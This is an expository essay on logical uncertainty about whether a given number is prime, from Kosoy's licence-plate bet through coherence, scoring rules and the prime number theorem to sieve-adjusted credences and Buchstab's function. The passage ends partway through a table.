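# What probability should a reasoner with limited computation give to "this number is prime"?

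## How can a number be prime with a probability between 0 and 1?

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. Arithmetic settles whether a given number is prime. For example, 53 is prime, but 51 isn't because it equals 3 × 17. A person or a program may have to answer before finishing the arithmetic, though. Such a *bounded reasoner* is unsure only because it hasn't done the computation, since the number's digits already determine the answer. This is usually called *logical uncertainty*. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, illustrates it with the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰. Only one digit is right, but nobody has the computing power to find it, so most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1 in 10.

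Statisticians and philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether probability theory can represent this kind of uncertainty. Primes make a good test case because number theorists know roughly how common they are, and a bet on whether a number is prime can be settled within a time known beforehand. Many other mathematical bets have no such guarantee. For example, a search for an odd perfect number (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors) might find one tomorrow, or it might run forever without settling whether one exists.

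### A bet on a licence plate

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016), a paper on approximate answers to yes-or-no problems, opens with a wager. Two friends are out walking when a car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate. One friend claims that the number is composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and offers odds of 10 to 1. The other friend, the bettor, stakes 1 and collects 10 if the number is prime.

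Whether to accept the bet depends on the bettor's *credence*, which is their degree of confidence in a statement, expressed as a number between 0 and 1 that they would bet on. A bettor with credence p in "7614829 is prime" expects to win 10p and lose 1 − p. These amounts are equal at p = 1/11, about 9.1%, so anyone with a higher credence should take the bet.

By the prime number theorem, about one in ln n of the integers near a large number n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Here ln n is 15.85, which gives a density of primes of 6.3%. A bettor who used only this density would decline, since the bet would lose about 0.31 on average for each unit staked. But the plate also shows that the number is odd, doesn't end in 5, and has digits that add up to 37, which isn't a multiple of 3. These checks rule out most composites and no large primes, so primes are more common among the numbers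 that pass. Kosoy multiplies the density by 2, 3/2 and 5/4 to account for this and gets about 22%. The paper rounds the density to 0.06 first; without the rounding, the answer is 23.7%. Either figure is far above the 9.1% needed to break even, so the bettor accepts. Checking only that the number is odd would have been enough, since that raises the probability to 12.6%.

The bettor loses. As Kosoy reports in a footnote, 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

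The loss is only weak evidence that 23.7% was a mistake, since someone who holds that credence expects to lose this bet about three times in four. Someone relying on the bare density would have given a composite number a probability of 93.7%, and the bettor gave it 76.3%, so the result favours the bare density by 1.23 to 1. The results from a run of similar plates would outweigh that. Among 100 numbers of this size that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide, about 24 are prime, so a bettor who took the friend's offer on all of them would win about 240 and lose about 76.

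The bettor's calculation in Kosoy's story depends on knowing that the friend must be guessing, since the friend has no special gift for mental arithmetic and has almost certainly never seen the car before. If the friend could factor seven-digit numbers in their head, the offer would itself be strong evidence that the number is composite, and the bettor would probably lose despite the generous odds.

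### Why ordinary probability theory answers 0 or 1

All of this sounds like everyday reasoning about chances, but neither standard interpretation of probability supports it. Frequentists take a probability to be a long-run frequency, and 7614829 is composite every time anyone checks it, so its frequency of being prime is 0. Bayesians take a probability to be a degree of confidence, but, as Kosoy points out, classical Bayesian theory recognises only uncertainty that comes from a lack of information, and the plate number already contains all the information needed to settle whether it is prime.

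Yuan's account shows exactly where the trouble enters. Write P(A) for the credence in statement A. An assignment of credences is *coherent* if it obeys three rules:

- a trivially true statement has credence 1;
- logically equivalent statements have equal credences;
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), for any A and B.

If a reasoner is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, the rule that equivalent statements get equal probability requires it to give every theorem probability 1, because the axioms make every theorem equivalent to a trivial truth. For example, one long multiplication proves that 7614829 = 271 × 28099, so the reasoner must give probability 1 to "7614829 is composite" and 0 to "7614829 is prime", even if it has never done the multiplication. Philosophers call such a reasoner *logically omniscient* because it gives probability 1 to every consequence of what it believes.

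Yuan credits the logician Haim Gaifman with a theorem that explains the same result another way. A coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over all the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold, and the credence in a statement is the chance that it holds in a structure drawn at random from that distribution. Theorems hold in every one of those structures, so they always get probability 1. Coherence therefore allows doubt about statements that the axioms don't decide, but not about whether the number on a licence plate is prime, because the axioms decide that.

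There is a serious argument for keeping the rules, which is that a bookie can sell an incoherent bettor a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The number on the plate is divisible by 271, the 58th prime, so a bookie who tries the primes in order finds the factor at the 58th division. A bettor who pays anything for a ticket on "prime" is then certain to lose money. The argument is sound, but under it a bettor who simply hasn't done the 58 divisions counts as inconsistent.

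*A Limited But Better Than Nothing Way To Assign Probabilities to Statements*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how this affects the ordinary process of gathering evidence. A woman has N pennies and wants to arrange them in a rectangle, which is impossible if N is prime (a single row doesn't count). She wants to estimate the chance that it's worth trying. One would expect her credence that N is prime to rise when she notices that N is odd, and again when she finds that its digits don't add up to a multiple of 3.

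Now suppose she counts the pennies and finds 53. Because 53 is prime, "N = 53" implies "N is prime", and a coherent reasoner gives a statement at least as much credence as anything that implies it. So P(N = 53) ≤ P(N is prime). She has just counted, so P(N = 53) is near 1, and P(N is prime) must be near 1 too. Coherence requires this before she checks whether N is divisible by 2 or 3, so those checks should barely change her credence. If she had counted 51, which is 3 × 17, her credence that N is prime would have had to be near 0 before any checks.

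A reader of the post objected that there was no puzzle, because two people who know different things should assign different probabilities. The reply was that someone who doesn't know whether 53 is prime can't work out the probability the theory assigns to her without first proving whether it is. I think the reply is right about coherence as Yuan defines it, because the rule covers equivalent statements whether or not the reasoner knows they are equivalent. The objection does suggest a way to repair the rule, by applying it only to statements the reasoner knows are equivalent.

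### Letting credences change through thought

In *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977), the statistician I. J. Good called a probability *dynamic* if it can change through thinking or calculation, without any new observation. In chess, his example, the rules and the position fix the result of perfect play, but a player's estimate of the winning chances changes as the analysis goes deeper. Good's view allows the penny-counter to raise her credence after each check and the bettor to go from 6.3% to 23.7%. He left open where such a probability should start and how far a given calculation should move it.

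L. J. Savage, whose axioms underlie much Bayesian decision theory, had conceded the difficulty ten years earlier. His theory obliged a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) answered him with the repair just described, replacing logical possibility with *personal* possibility. Roughly, a state of affairs is personally possible for someone who doesn't know it to be false. A person may know A and that A implies B, and still not know B until they draw the inference. The penny-counter doesn't know that 53 is prime, so "N = 53 and N is composite" is personally possible for her, and the inequality that pushed her credence to 1 doesn't yet apply.

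This permits an intermediate credence but gives no reason to prefer 23.7% to 2% or 90%. It also permits laziness, since a bettor who never looks at the last digit of the plate breaks none of Hacking's rules.

Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) comes closer to assigning actual numbers. It requires credences to obey the laws of probability only within a limited set of sentences, and only as far as the reasoner can carry out the deductions among them. A proof that uses sentences outside the set doesn't constrain the credences. One of Gaifman's examples is Marin Mersenne, the seventeenth-century French friar and mathematician, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. It is the product of 193707721 and 761838257287. A logically omniscient reasoner with Mersenne's belief would be committed to a contradiction, and therefore to every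 statement, but the mistake did not damage the rest of Mersenne's arithmetic. Gaifman compared it to a false belief about "some far away island", because few known deductions connected it to anything else Mersenne believed.

A drawback of Gaifman's approach is that credences depend on the stock of sentences. If the stock gains "271 divides 7614829" and the reasoner has the means to check it, the credence that 7614829 is prime falls to 0. Gaifman accepted that such probabilities shift with context, but a bettor still needs to know which context to use.

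In the conference slides *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) discuss what they call Savage's challenge, which is how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn from mere thinking or computing. They had taken up the same question in a 2012 article, *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* The slides list two existing strategies. One is to loosen the requirement that a reasoner who has credences in some statements must also have them in every logical combination of those statements. Gaifman's limited stock is an example of this strategy. The other comes from Good, who imagined a "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who sees all the data and passes on only part of it. The statistician stays coherent about that part but gives up the principle of total evidence, which is that a reasoner should use everything it knows.

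The LessWrong post *A Limited But Better Than Nothing Way To Assign Probabilities to Statements* proposes much the same method for primes, using an imaginary robot that reasons coherently but doesn't know the axioms of arithmetic. To this robot, "prime" is only a label. It starts with a few facts, such as the density of primes, that half of all numbers are odd, and that all primes except 2 are odd. When it learns that a number is odd, it uses Bayes' theorem to double its probability that the number is prime. In a timed game of picking out primes, this robot would beat a fully informed one that had to finish testing each number.

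The discussion below the post brought out two weaknesses. The robot still has to be omniscient about pure logic, and deciding whether a long logical formula can be satisfied may be as infeasible as factoring. Worse, a robot given a few chosen facts can become certain of a falsehood. For example, a simple random model of the cubes implies that x³ + y³ = z³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, but it has none. The trick works well on primes because they behave much like a random sequence in many respects, and whoever chooses the robot's facts has to know that first.

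Another comment offered a version without the concealment: start from the density of primes and treat each completed calculation as new evidence. The commenter tried it on 442537 and got 18%, then 35% after noticing that the number is odd. The method is sensible, but the commenter used a base-10 logarithm. With the natural logarithm, the figures are 7.7% and 15.4%. At the friend's odds of 10 to 1, someone who had not yet checked anything should decline the bet at 7.7%, but would accept it at 18%.

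Seidenfeld and colleagues would rather admit the incoherence and measure it. Their *rate of incoherence* is, roughly, the loss that a bookie can guarantee, relative to the size of the stakes. Because 7614829 is composite, paying 0.237 for a ticket that pays 1 if it is prime means a sure loss of 0.237 per unit of payout, and paying 0.5 is worse. So some incoherent credences are worse than others. For a single number, however, the least incoherent credence is always the truth value, 0 for a composite and 1 for a prime, and someone who could aim at that wouldn't need a credence.

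### How to judge a credence when the answer is already fixed

If coherence can't select the right number, we need another standard, and most of the later work uses performance over many cases. The simplest such standard is *calibration*, the agreement between stated credences and frequencies. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, about 24% of the numbers to which they give a 24% probability of being prime are prime. This standard uses frequencies without requiring one for 7614829 alone.

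A calibrated reasoner can still ignore useful information. Someone who gives 6.3% to every number near 7.6 million, whatever its last digit, is calibrated over that whole range. Someone who gives 0 to the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 and 23.7% to the rest is also calibrated, but only the second person can see that the friend's bet is worth taking.

A *proper scoring rule* separates them. It is a penalty on credences whose expected value is lowest for a person who reports what they really believe. Let p be the credence that a number is prime, and let x be 1 if it is prime and 0 if it isn't. The two usual rules are:

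- the Brier score, (p − x)²;
- the log score, −ln p if the number is prime and −ln(1 − p) if it is composite.

Suppose that a share q of the numbers in question are prime. A forecaster who always answers p then has an average Brier penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is proper. Averaged over all numbers near 7.6 million, the score is 0.059 for the forecaster above who ignores the digits and 0.048 for the one who checks them.

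The table applies both rules to numbers like the bettor's, which are near 7.6 million and not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The figures are based on 23.7% of these numbers being prime.

| Credence in "prime" | Brier score if composite | Brier score if prime | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.237 | infinite |
| 6.3% | 0.004 | 0.878 | 0.211 | 0.704 |
| 23.7% | 0.056 | 0.583 | 0.181 | 0.547 |
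| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

On the licence plate alone, a probability of 0 scores best. Over many plates, always answering 0 scores worse than always answering 6.3%, and under the log score a single prime brings an infinite penalty. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does, so the two can rank the same pair of forecasters differently.

Every average in the table depends on a choice of cases. The *reference class* is the set of cases whose frequency one uses to set or judge a credence. The plate number belongs to many reference classes: the integers near 7.6 million (6.3% prime), those among them that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide (23.7%), the multiples of 271 greater than 271 (none), and the class containing only 7614829 (none). The narrower classes give better answers, and the last two give a perfect one. But the bettor can't tell in the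 time available that the number is a multiple of 271, and so can't use that class. A reference class is useful for setting a credence only if the reasoner can recognise its members.

That is why the *normative target*, the credence a reasoner ought to have, depends on computing budget as well as information, and reasoners can have different targets for the same number without contradiction. For someone who hears only that a car's number is around 7.6 million, the target is about 6.3%. For someone who sees the plate but can check divisibility only by 2, 3 and 5, it is 23.7%, and for someone who sees it and has time for 58 divisions, it is 0.

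A reasoner's computation budget may not always determine a single correct probability. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) uses probability theory and the theory of algorithms to construct a normative model of fair bets on unproven mathematical statements. It connects this model with Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs, which establish a result only with high probability. MacFie holds that some subjectivity would be inherent in such probabilities. This is plausible for most conjectures, because there is no obvious population of similar conjectures to count. Probabilities for primes are less subjective, because anyone can count the proportion of numbers near 7614829 that are prime and compare it with 1/ln n.

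## How good an answer is the density of primes, 1/ln n?

The bettor's starting figure of 6.3% comes from the prime number theorem. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, the theorem is that the ratio of π(x) to x/ln x approaches 1 as x grows. Carl Friedrich Gauss was studying the distribution of primes by the age of 16, according to his later account. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the theorem in 1896.

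A bettor needs the share of primes among numbers close to x. The interval from x to x + h contains π(x + h) − π(x) primes. If h is a fixed fraction of x, say a tenth, the prime number theorem implies that this difference is close to h/ln x once x is large. The interval contains h integers, so the share of primes among them is close to 1/ln x.

When h is small, only a very accurate estimate of π(x) supports a claim about the interval. Suppose a formula gives π(x) to within 0.1%. The error could then be as large as 0.1% of all the primes up to x, which is about the number of primes in an interval a thousandth as long as x.

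### Adding up the density

If the share of primes near t is 1/ln t, the natural estimate for the number of primes up to x is that density added up from 0 to x. This is the *logarithmic integral*, li(x) = ∫₀ˣ dt/ln t. (Mathematicians have a standard way around t = 1, where 1/ln t is infinite.)

The simpler formula x/ln x underestimates the number of primes below x because it applies the density at x to every smaller number, and smaller numbers are prime more often. Integrating by parts gives li(x) ≈ x/ln x + x/(ln x)² + 2x/(ln x)³ + …, so x/ln x is too low by a fraction of about 1/ln x, which is 7% at a million and 3.6% at a trillion.

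| x | Primes up to x | x/ln x | li(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 168 | 145 | 178 |
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 72,382 | 78,628 |
| 10⁹ | 50,847,534 | 48,254,942 | 50,849,235 |
| 10¹² | 37,607,912,018 | 36,191,206,825 | 37,607,950,281 |

Someone who knows only that a number lies between 1 and 20,000 should take the average density, li(20,000)/20,000, or 11.4%, as the probability that it is prime. Someone who knows that it is close to 20,000 should use the local density, 1/ln 20,000, or 10.1%.

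Now take a forecaster who gives every integer n from 1,000 to 20,000 a credence of 1/ln n. Those 19,001 credences add up to 2,111, an average of 11.1%. The range actually contains 2,094 primes, or 11.0%. The match holds within the range too:

| Range | Sum of 1/ln n | Primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 137.2 | 135 |
| 2,000 to 5,000 | 369.5 | 366 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 561.9 | 560 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 1,042.5 | 1,033 |

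The estimate is slightly high in every row because li(x), in effect, counts the square of a prime as half a prime, the cube as a third, and so on. Between 1,000 and 20,000 these powers add 15 to the count, raising it from 2,094 to 2,109. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often, but the first time is probably around 10³¹⁶.

So 1/ln n is well calibrated here but not very informative. It falls only from 14.5% at 1,000 to 10.1% at 20,000, and a constant forecast of 11% would have almost the same Brier score (both are about 0.098, differing by roughly 0.0001).

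### Cramér's random primes

In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér treated the density as a probability. In his model, a random set includes each integer n from 3 upwards with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Mathematicians ask which facts about the random set also hold for the primes.

The model predicts the total number of primes in a range well. From 1,000 to 20,000, it gives an expected count of 2,111 with a standard deviation of about 43, and the true count is well within that spread. More generally, Banks, Ford and Tao (2019) explain in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* that the count of random "primes" up to x differs from li(x) by at most √x times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of x. The same statement about the real primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

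It also gives a reasonable idea of the longest stretches without primes. In the model, the largest gap between consecutive members of the set up to x is about (ln x)². Among the real primes up to 10¹⁸, the gap that comes closest to this has length 1,132 and follows 1693182318746371, where (ln x)² is about 1,230. An interval of 1,132 integers around there contains about 32 primes on average.

The model ignores divisibility, so half of its "primes" are even. This causes errors when a question involves several numbers at once. For example, the model produces about 500 runs of three consecutive integers below a million that are all "prime", but no such runs of primes exist, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. The credence for a single number known only by its size is unaffected. Such a number is even half the time, and averaging 0 for even numbers with 2/ln n for odd ones gives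 1/ln n.

The density 1/ln n can give the wrong count of primes in a short interval. In Cramér's model, every interval much longer than (ln x)² contains close to the expected number of "primes" once x is large. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that this is false for the actual primes. For any fixed power A greater than 1, there are arbitrarily large x for which the interval from x to x + (ln x)^A contains more primes than the density implies, by a fixed proportion, and others for which it contains fewer, also by a fixed proportion.

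To see how this can happen, let Q be the 416-digit product of the 168 primes below 1,000. For any of these primes p, a multiple of Q plus m is divisible by p exactly when m is. So among the million numbers after any multiple of Q, the only ones with no prime factor below 1,000 are those where m is 1 or a prime between 1,000 and a million. There are 78,331 of them, compared with about 81,000 in an ordinary stretch of a million integers. With about 3% fewer candidates, one should expect about 3% fewer primes. As the numbers x grow, the shortage in intervals of length about (ln x)² approaches 11%.

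### Models that know about small divisors

Andrew Granville corrected Cramér's model by accounting for divisibility by small primes. For integers between x and 2x, his version first removes every number with a prime factor up to a bound A slightly smaller than ln x. It then keeps each remaining number with a probability raised just enough to restore the overall density to 1/ln n. If the bound were 5, 8 of every 30 integers would remain, and each would get a probability of 3.75/ln n. For the licence plate, that probability is 23.7%, the same as in the bettor's own calculation. Granville's model reproduces Maier's irregularities, and it gives the right frequency of prime patterns, such as pairs that differ by 2, if a conjecture of G. H. Hardy and Littlewood is correct.

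Banks and colleagues replace the coin tosses with a random sieve. For each prime p, they pick one remainder at random and strike out every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by p. An integer n belongs to the random set if it is not struck out for any prime up to about n^0.56. The sieve of Eratosthenes finds the real primes in much the same way, except that the remainder is always 0 and the primes go up to √n.

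The model uses an odd exponent because the obvious one, 1/2, gives the wrong density. Treating divisibility by each prime up to √n as an independent chance event gives a probability of about 1.12/ln n that none of them divides n, which is 12% too high. Using the primes up to n instead gives half as much. Hardy and Littlewood thought this discrepancy was enough to discredit the argument, and added that "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics." Banks and colleagues choose the cutoff that gives a density of 1/ln n, so their model can't be evidence for that density. They prove that a set built this way has a count up to x that differs from li(x) by at most √x times a power of ln x, and that it satisfies a version of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture.

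The corrected models predict larger maximum gaps than Cramér's does, at 1.12 (ln x)² or more. The tables of known gaps can't yet show which prediction is right, since the highest ratio of a gap to (ln x)² for primes between 7 and 10¹⁸ is 0.92.

### What the Riemann hypothesis adds

Random models suggest how far π(x) should stray from li(x), and the Riemann hypothesis, if true, implies a bound of about that size. The hypothesis is about the Riemann zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex values of s. The zeros of this function appear in an exact formula for a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to x, in which each prime p and each of its powers counts as ln p. The count equals x, minus a term x^ρ/ρ for each zero ρ whose real part is between 0 and 1, minus some small leftovers. Each term x^ρ/ρ is a wave whose height grows like x raised to the real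 part of ρ. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these real parts equal 1/2, so that no wave grows faster than √x.

*Analytic Number Theory and Algebraic Asymptotic Analysis* (2024) measures the size of the error in li(x) by Θ, the smallest exponent t for which the error stays within a constant multiple of x^t ln x. The Riemann hypothesis is the statement that Θ = 1/2. Nobody had been able to rule out the worst case, Θ = 1, in which de la Vallée Poussin's error bound from the 1890s would have been close to the best possible.

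On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof.

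That removes the condition from a bound that Lowell Schoenfeld published in 1976. For every x from 2,657 upwards,

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π,

where the π on the right is the one from circles. Take x = 10¹⁰⁰. Then √x is 10⁵⁰ and ln x is 230.26, so the error is less than 9.2 × 10⁵⁰. The number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰ is about 4.36 × 10⁹⁷, so li(x) gives it to within about 2 parts in 10⁴⁷.

The proof makes no difference for numbers the size of a licence plate, because Johnston (2021), in *Improving bounds on prime counting functions*, had already shown that Schoenfeld's bound holds up to 1.1 × 10²⁶, using a computer check of the zeros up to a height of 3 × 10¹². At 7614829 the bound allows an error of up to 1,740 in a count of about 516,000 primes, or 0.3%. The proof helps with larger numbers, such as the primes with hundreds of digits in cryptographic keys.

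### How short an interval the density can cover

The estimated count of primes can be wrong at both ends of an interval, so near 7614829 Schoenfeld's bound guarantees the density to within 10% only for intervals of about 570,000 integers or more. That guarantee covers even the worst interval. In Cramér's model, an interval of 6,000 integers would be long enough for the same accuracy about 19 times in 20.

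The guarantee is much stronger for large numbers. For any given first 44 digits, there are 10⁵⁶ numbers with 100 digits that begin with them, and the bound implies that the share of primes among these is within half a percent of 1/ln n in relative terms (1/ln n is itself about 0.43% here). Learning the first 44 digits of a 100-digit number therefore gives a reasoner no reason to move from 1/ln n.

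*A Conditional Explicit Result for the Prime Number Theorem in Short Intervals* (Dudek, 2019) reviews how short an interval near x can be and still have a density of primes close to 1/ln x. Roger Heath-Brown had shown, without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that a length of about x^(7/12) is enough when x is large. Atle Selberg had shown in 1943 that, under the hypothesis, any length that grows faster than √x · ln x is enough. Dudek, also assuming the hypothesis, proves a version of Selberg's result with explicit numbers, valid from x = 20,000. For the 100-digit example, it roughly halves the margin of error that Schoenfeld's bound allows.

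Intervals of length √x are far longer than the intervals of length (ln x)^A in which Maier found exceptions. Selberg proved another theorem, also assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that covers most of the range between them. If the interval length grows faster than (ln x)², the density is right for almost all starting points x. Maier's exceptions are rare; in the example above, multiples of Q occur about once every 10⁴¹⁵ integers. Someone who knew that a number lay just after a multiple of Q would know something about its small divisors as well as its size.

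### Who should answer 1/ln n

The density is the right credence for someone who knows only a number's approximate size and has no reason to think anyone chose it for being prime or composite. The clearest case is a number drawn at random from all 100-digit numbers, for which the credence is 0.44%, or about 1 in 230.

Both conditions can easily fail. A question-setter who wants a fair quiz may make half the numbers prime, which makes 1/ln n far too low. People asked about a number also rarely know only its size, because they can usually see its digits. In the licence plate example, the bettor's few checks on the digits changed the credence far more than the 0.3% error that Schoenfeld's bound allows in the count of primes.

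## What should the credence become once small divisors are ruled out?

The natural logarithm of 17077 is 9.745, so the density of primes near it is 1/9.745, or 10.3%. A reasoner who has done no division yet should start with that credence. If the reasoner then finds that a small prime divides 17077, the credence drops to 0. If the prime doesn't divide it, the credence should rise, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount.

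Let p be the small prime. A prime number larger than p always passes the check, because p can't divide it. An integer picked at random passes with probability 1 − 1/p, because p divides one integer in every p. So

P(prime, given that p doesn't divide n) = P(prime) × 1/(1 − 1/p) = P(prime) × p/(p − 1).

For 2, 3 and 5 this gives the licence-plate bettor's multipliers of 2, 3/2 and 5/4. Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 integers near 17077, about 103 are prime. Removing the even ones leaves 500 integers, including the same 103 primes, so the share of primes doubles to about 20.5%.

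The pass rate 1 − 1/p covers all integers, primes included, but it is easy to mistake for the rate among composites alone. Near 17077, primes make up about a fifth of the odd numbers, so only 44% of composites are odd. Someone who uses 50% instead gets a credence of 18.6% that an odd number is prime, when it should be 20.5%.

Under the rule, the credence also stays the same until a check is done. Before the reasoner looks at the last digit, the credence is equally likely to become 0 or 20.5%, and these average to the original 10.3%.

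### Why the multipliers for different primes combine

Multiplying the credence by 2 and then by 3/2 is correct only if odd numbers are multiples of 3 as often as other numbers are. They are, by the Chinese remainder theorem. Okounkov (2022), in *Rhymes in primes*, illustrates the theorem with last digits. Dividing a number by 2 leaves one of two remainders, and dividing it by 5 leaves one of five, which makes ten possible pairs. Each pair corresponds to exactly one last digit; for example, remainders 1 and 2 correspond to 7. So 1/2 × 4/5 of the ten digits, namely 1, 3, 7 and 9, are divisible by neither 2 nor 5.

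The same holds for any set of different primes. If Q is their product, any Q consecutive integers contain each combination of remainders exactly once, and the share of integers that none of the primes divides is the product of the separate factors 1 − 1/p. A reasoner who has ruled out every prime up to some bound z should therefore hold a credence of about

(1/ln n) × the product of p/(p − 1) over all primes p up to z.

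The credence should become the *sieve-adjusted density*, the share of primes among integers near n that have no prime factor up to z. The order of the checks doesn't matter, and a reasoner who skips a prime leaves out its multiplier. Checking composite divisors adds nothing, because a number that isn't divisible by 2 can't be divisible by 4 or 6.

### The ladder for 17077

The number 17077 is prime, so it passes every check for a smaller prime divisor, and the credence that it is prime rises. The table compares this rise with a direct count. There are 202 primes between 16,000 and 18,000, and the last column gives their share of the integers in that range that pass the same checks.

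| Ruled out all primes up to | Credence for 17077 | Actual share of primes, 16,000 to 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 30.3% |
| 5 | 38.5% | 37.8% |
| 7 | 44.9% | 44.2% |
| 29 | 65.0% | 63.9% |
| 61 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 97 | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| 113 | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| 127 | 90.1% | 99.0% |

Passing the checks for the ten primes from 2 to 29 raises the credence that a number near 17077 is prime from 10.3% to 65%, and the first few checks improve the Brier score most. A reasoner who gives 0 to every number that fails a check and credence q to every survivor has an average Brier penalty of (1/ln n)(1 − q) over the integers near n, because failures incur no penalty and survivors incur q(1 − q) on average. Near 17077, the penalty starts at 0.092. The checks for 2, 3 and 5 reduce it to 0.063, and the next seven checks together reduce it by nearly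 the same amount, to 0.036.

The bottom of the table is wrong, though. The square root of 17077 is 130.7, and a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The last prime below 130.7 is 127. Someone who has tried all 31 primes up to 127 without success has proved that 17077 is prime, and the credence should be 1. The formula gives 0.90. (The last entry in the right-hand column isn't quite 100% only because two composites near the top of the range, 17161 = 131² and 17947 = 131 × 137, have no factor as small as 127.)

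### What goes wrong near the square root

The formula's value keeps rising with each new prime after 127 and passes 1 at the prime 227. A credence can't exceed 1, so some assumption behind the multipliers must have failed.

The assumption is that p divides one in every p survivors. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees this over a complete block of Q integers, where Q is the product of the primes up to p. But Q grows very fast. It is 30,030 for the primes up to 13, already more than 17077, and has 49 digits for the primes up to 127. A reasoner interested in numbers near 17077 is looking at a tiny part of such a block, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the same proportion there. Ford writes in *Anatomy of Integers and Random Permutations Course Lecture Notes* that divisibility by different primes is close to independent as long as the primes are small.

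A multiple of p near n has the form p × k, where k is about n/p. When the reasoner gets to p, the only such multiples left after the earlier checks are those where k has no prime factor below p.

When p is small, numbers with no prime factor below p are about as common near n/p as near n, so p divides about one survivor in p. When p is just under √n, k is only about √n, so it has to be prime, and about 1/ln √n, or 2/ln n, of the numbers near √n are prime. By then nearly all the survivors near n are prime too, and they make up about 1/ln n of the numbers there. So p divides about two survivors in every p, twice as many as the multiplier allows for.

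Each late check removes a larger share of the remaining candidates than the formula assumes, so passing it should raise the credence by more than the formula gives. For example, between 16,000 and 18,000, the range around 17077, 208 integers have no prime factor up to 113, and 127 divides four of them (127 × 127, 127 × 131, 127 × 137 and 127 × 139). That is 1 in 52, whereas the multiplier 127/126 assumes 1 in 127.

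### Mertens' theorem and the ceiling of 0.89

The shortfall isn't peculiar to 17077. In 1874 Franz Mertens worked out how fast the product of the multipliers grows. For large z,

the product of p/(p − 1) over all primes p up to z ≈ e^γ × ln z,

where γ is Euler's constant, 0.5772 (the amount by which 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N exceeds ln N when N is large), and e^γ is 1.781. So the credence after ruling out every prime up to z is about

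1.781 × ln z / ln n.

Because a number's logarithm is proportional to its number of digits, the credence is about 18% if the bound z has a tenth as many digits as n, whether n has 100 digits or 1,000.

At z = √n the ratio of logarithms is 1/2 and the formula gives 0.89, however large n is. The random sieve of Banks and colleagues avoids this 12% discrepancy by using a cutoff of n^0.56, where Mertens' formula reaches 1. For 17077 that cutoff is about 238, but the exact product gives a credence of 1 slightly sooner, at 227, because Mertens' approximation is a little low for small z. At z = 29 it gives a multiplier of 6.00, while the true product is 6.33, so for small bounds it is better to multiply out the fractions.

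### The correct limit: Buchstab's function

To get the right answer for any z, one has to count the survivors directly. Mathematicians call an integer *rough* if all its prime factors exceed some bound. Let u = ln n / ln z, so that z is the u-th root of n; u = 2 means that z is the square root, and u = 3 the cube root. Weingartner (2026), in *Explicit bounds for Buchstab's function*, states the result that the Soviet mathematician Alexander Buchstab proved in 1937. The number of integers up to n whose prime factors all exceed z is about n × ω(u)/ln z, where ω is a particular function now named after him. There are about n/ln n primes up to n, so dividing one count by the other gives

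credence = 1/(u × ω(u)).

For u between 1 and 2, ω(u) is 1/u, so the formula now gives a credence of exactly 1, as it should when the checks have reached the square root.

For u between 2 and 3, ω(u) is (1 + ln(u − 1))/u, so the credence is 1/(1 + ln(u − 1)). This can be derived by hand. If z lies between the cube root and the square root of n, a survivor near n is either prime or the product of exactly two primes, both larger than z, since three such primes would multiply to more than n. Call the smaller of the two p. The share of integers near n that equal p times another prime is 1/(p × ln(n/p)), and the task is to add this up for all primes p from z to √n. Write p as nˢ, so that s runs from 1/u to 1/2. By another theorem of Mertens, the reciprocals of the primes between nˢ and a slightly higher power nˢ⁺ᵈˢ add up to about ds/s. The total is then

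(1/ln n) × ∫ ds/(s(1 − s)), from s = 1/u to 1/2, which equals ln(u − 1)/ln n.

Suppose n has no prime factor up to n^(1/u), where 2 < u ≤ 3. Then n is either prime or a product of two primes. Among numbers near n, about 1/ln n are prime and about ln(u − 1)/ln n are products of two primes that pass the same test, so the credence that n is prime should be about 1/(1 + ln(u − 1)).

| u | Bound z | Multipliers (e^γ/u) | Correct limit |
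|---|---|---|---|
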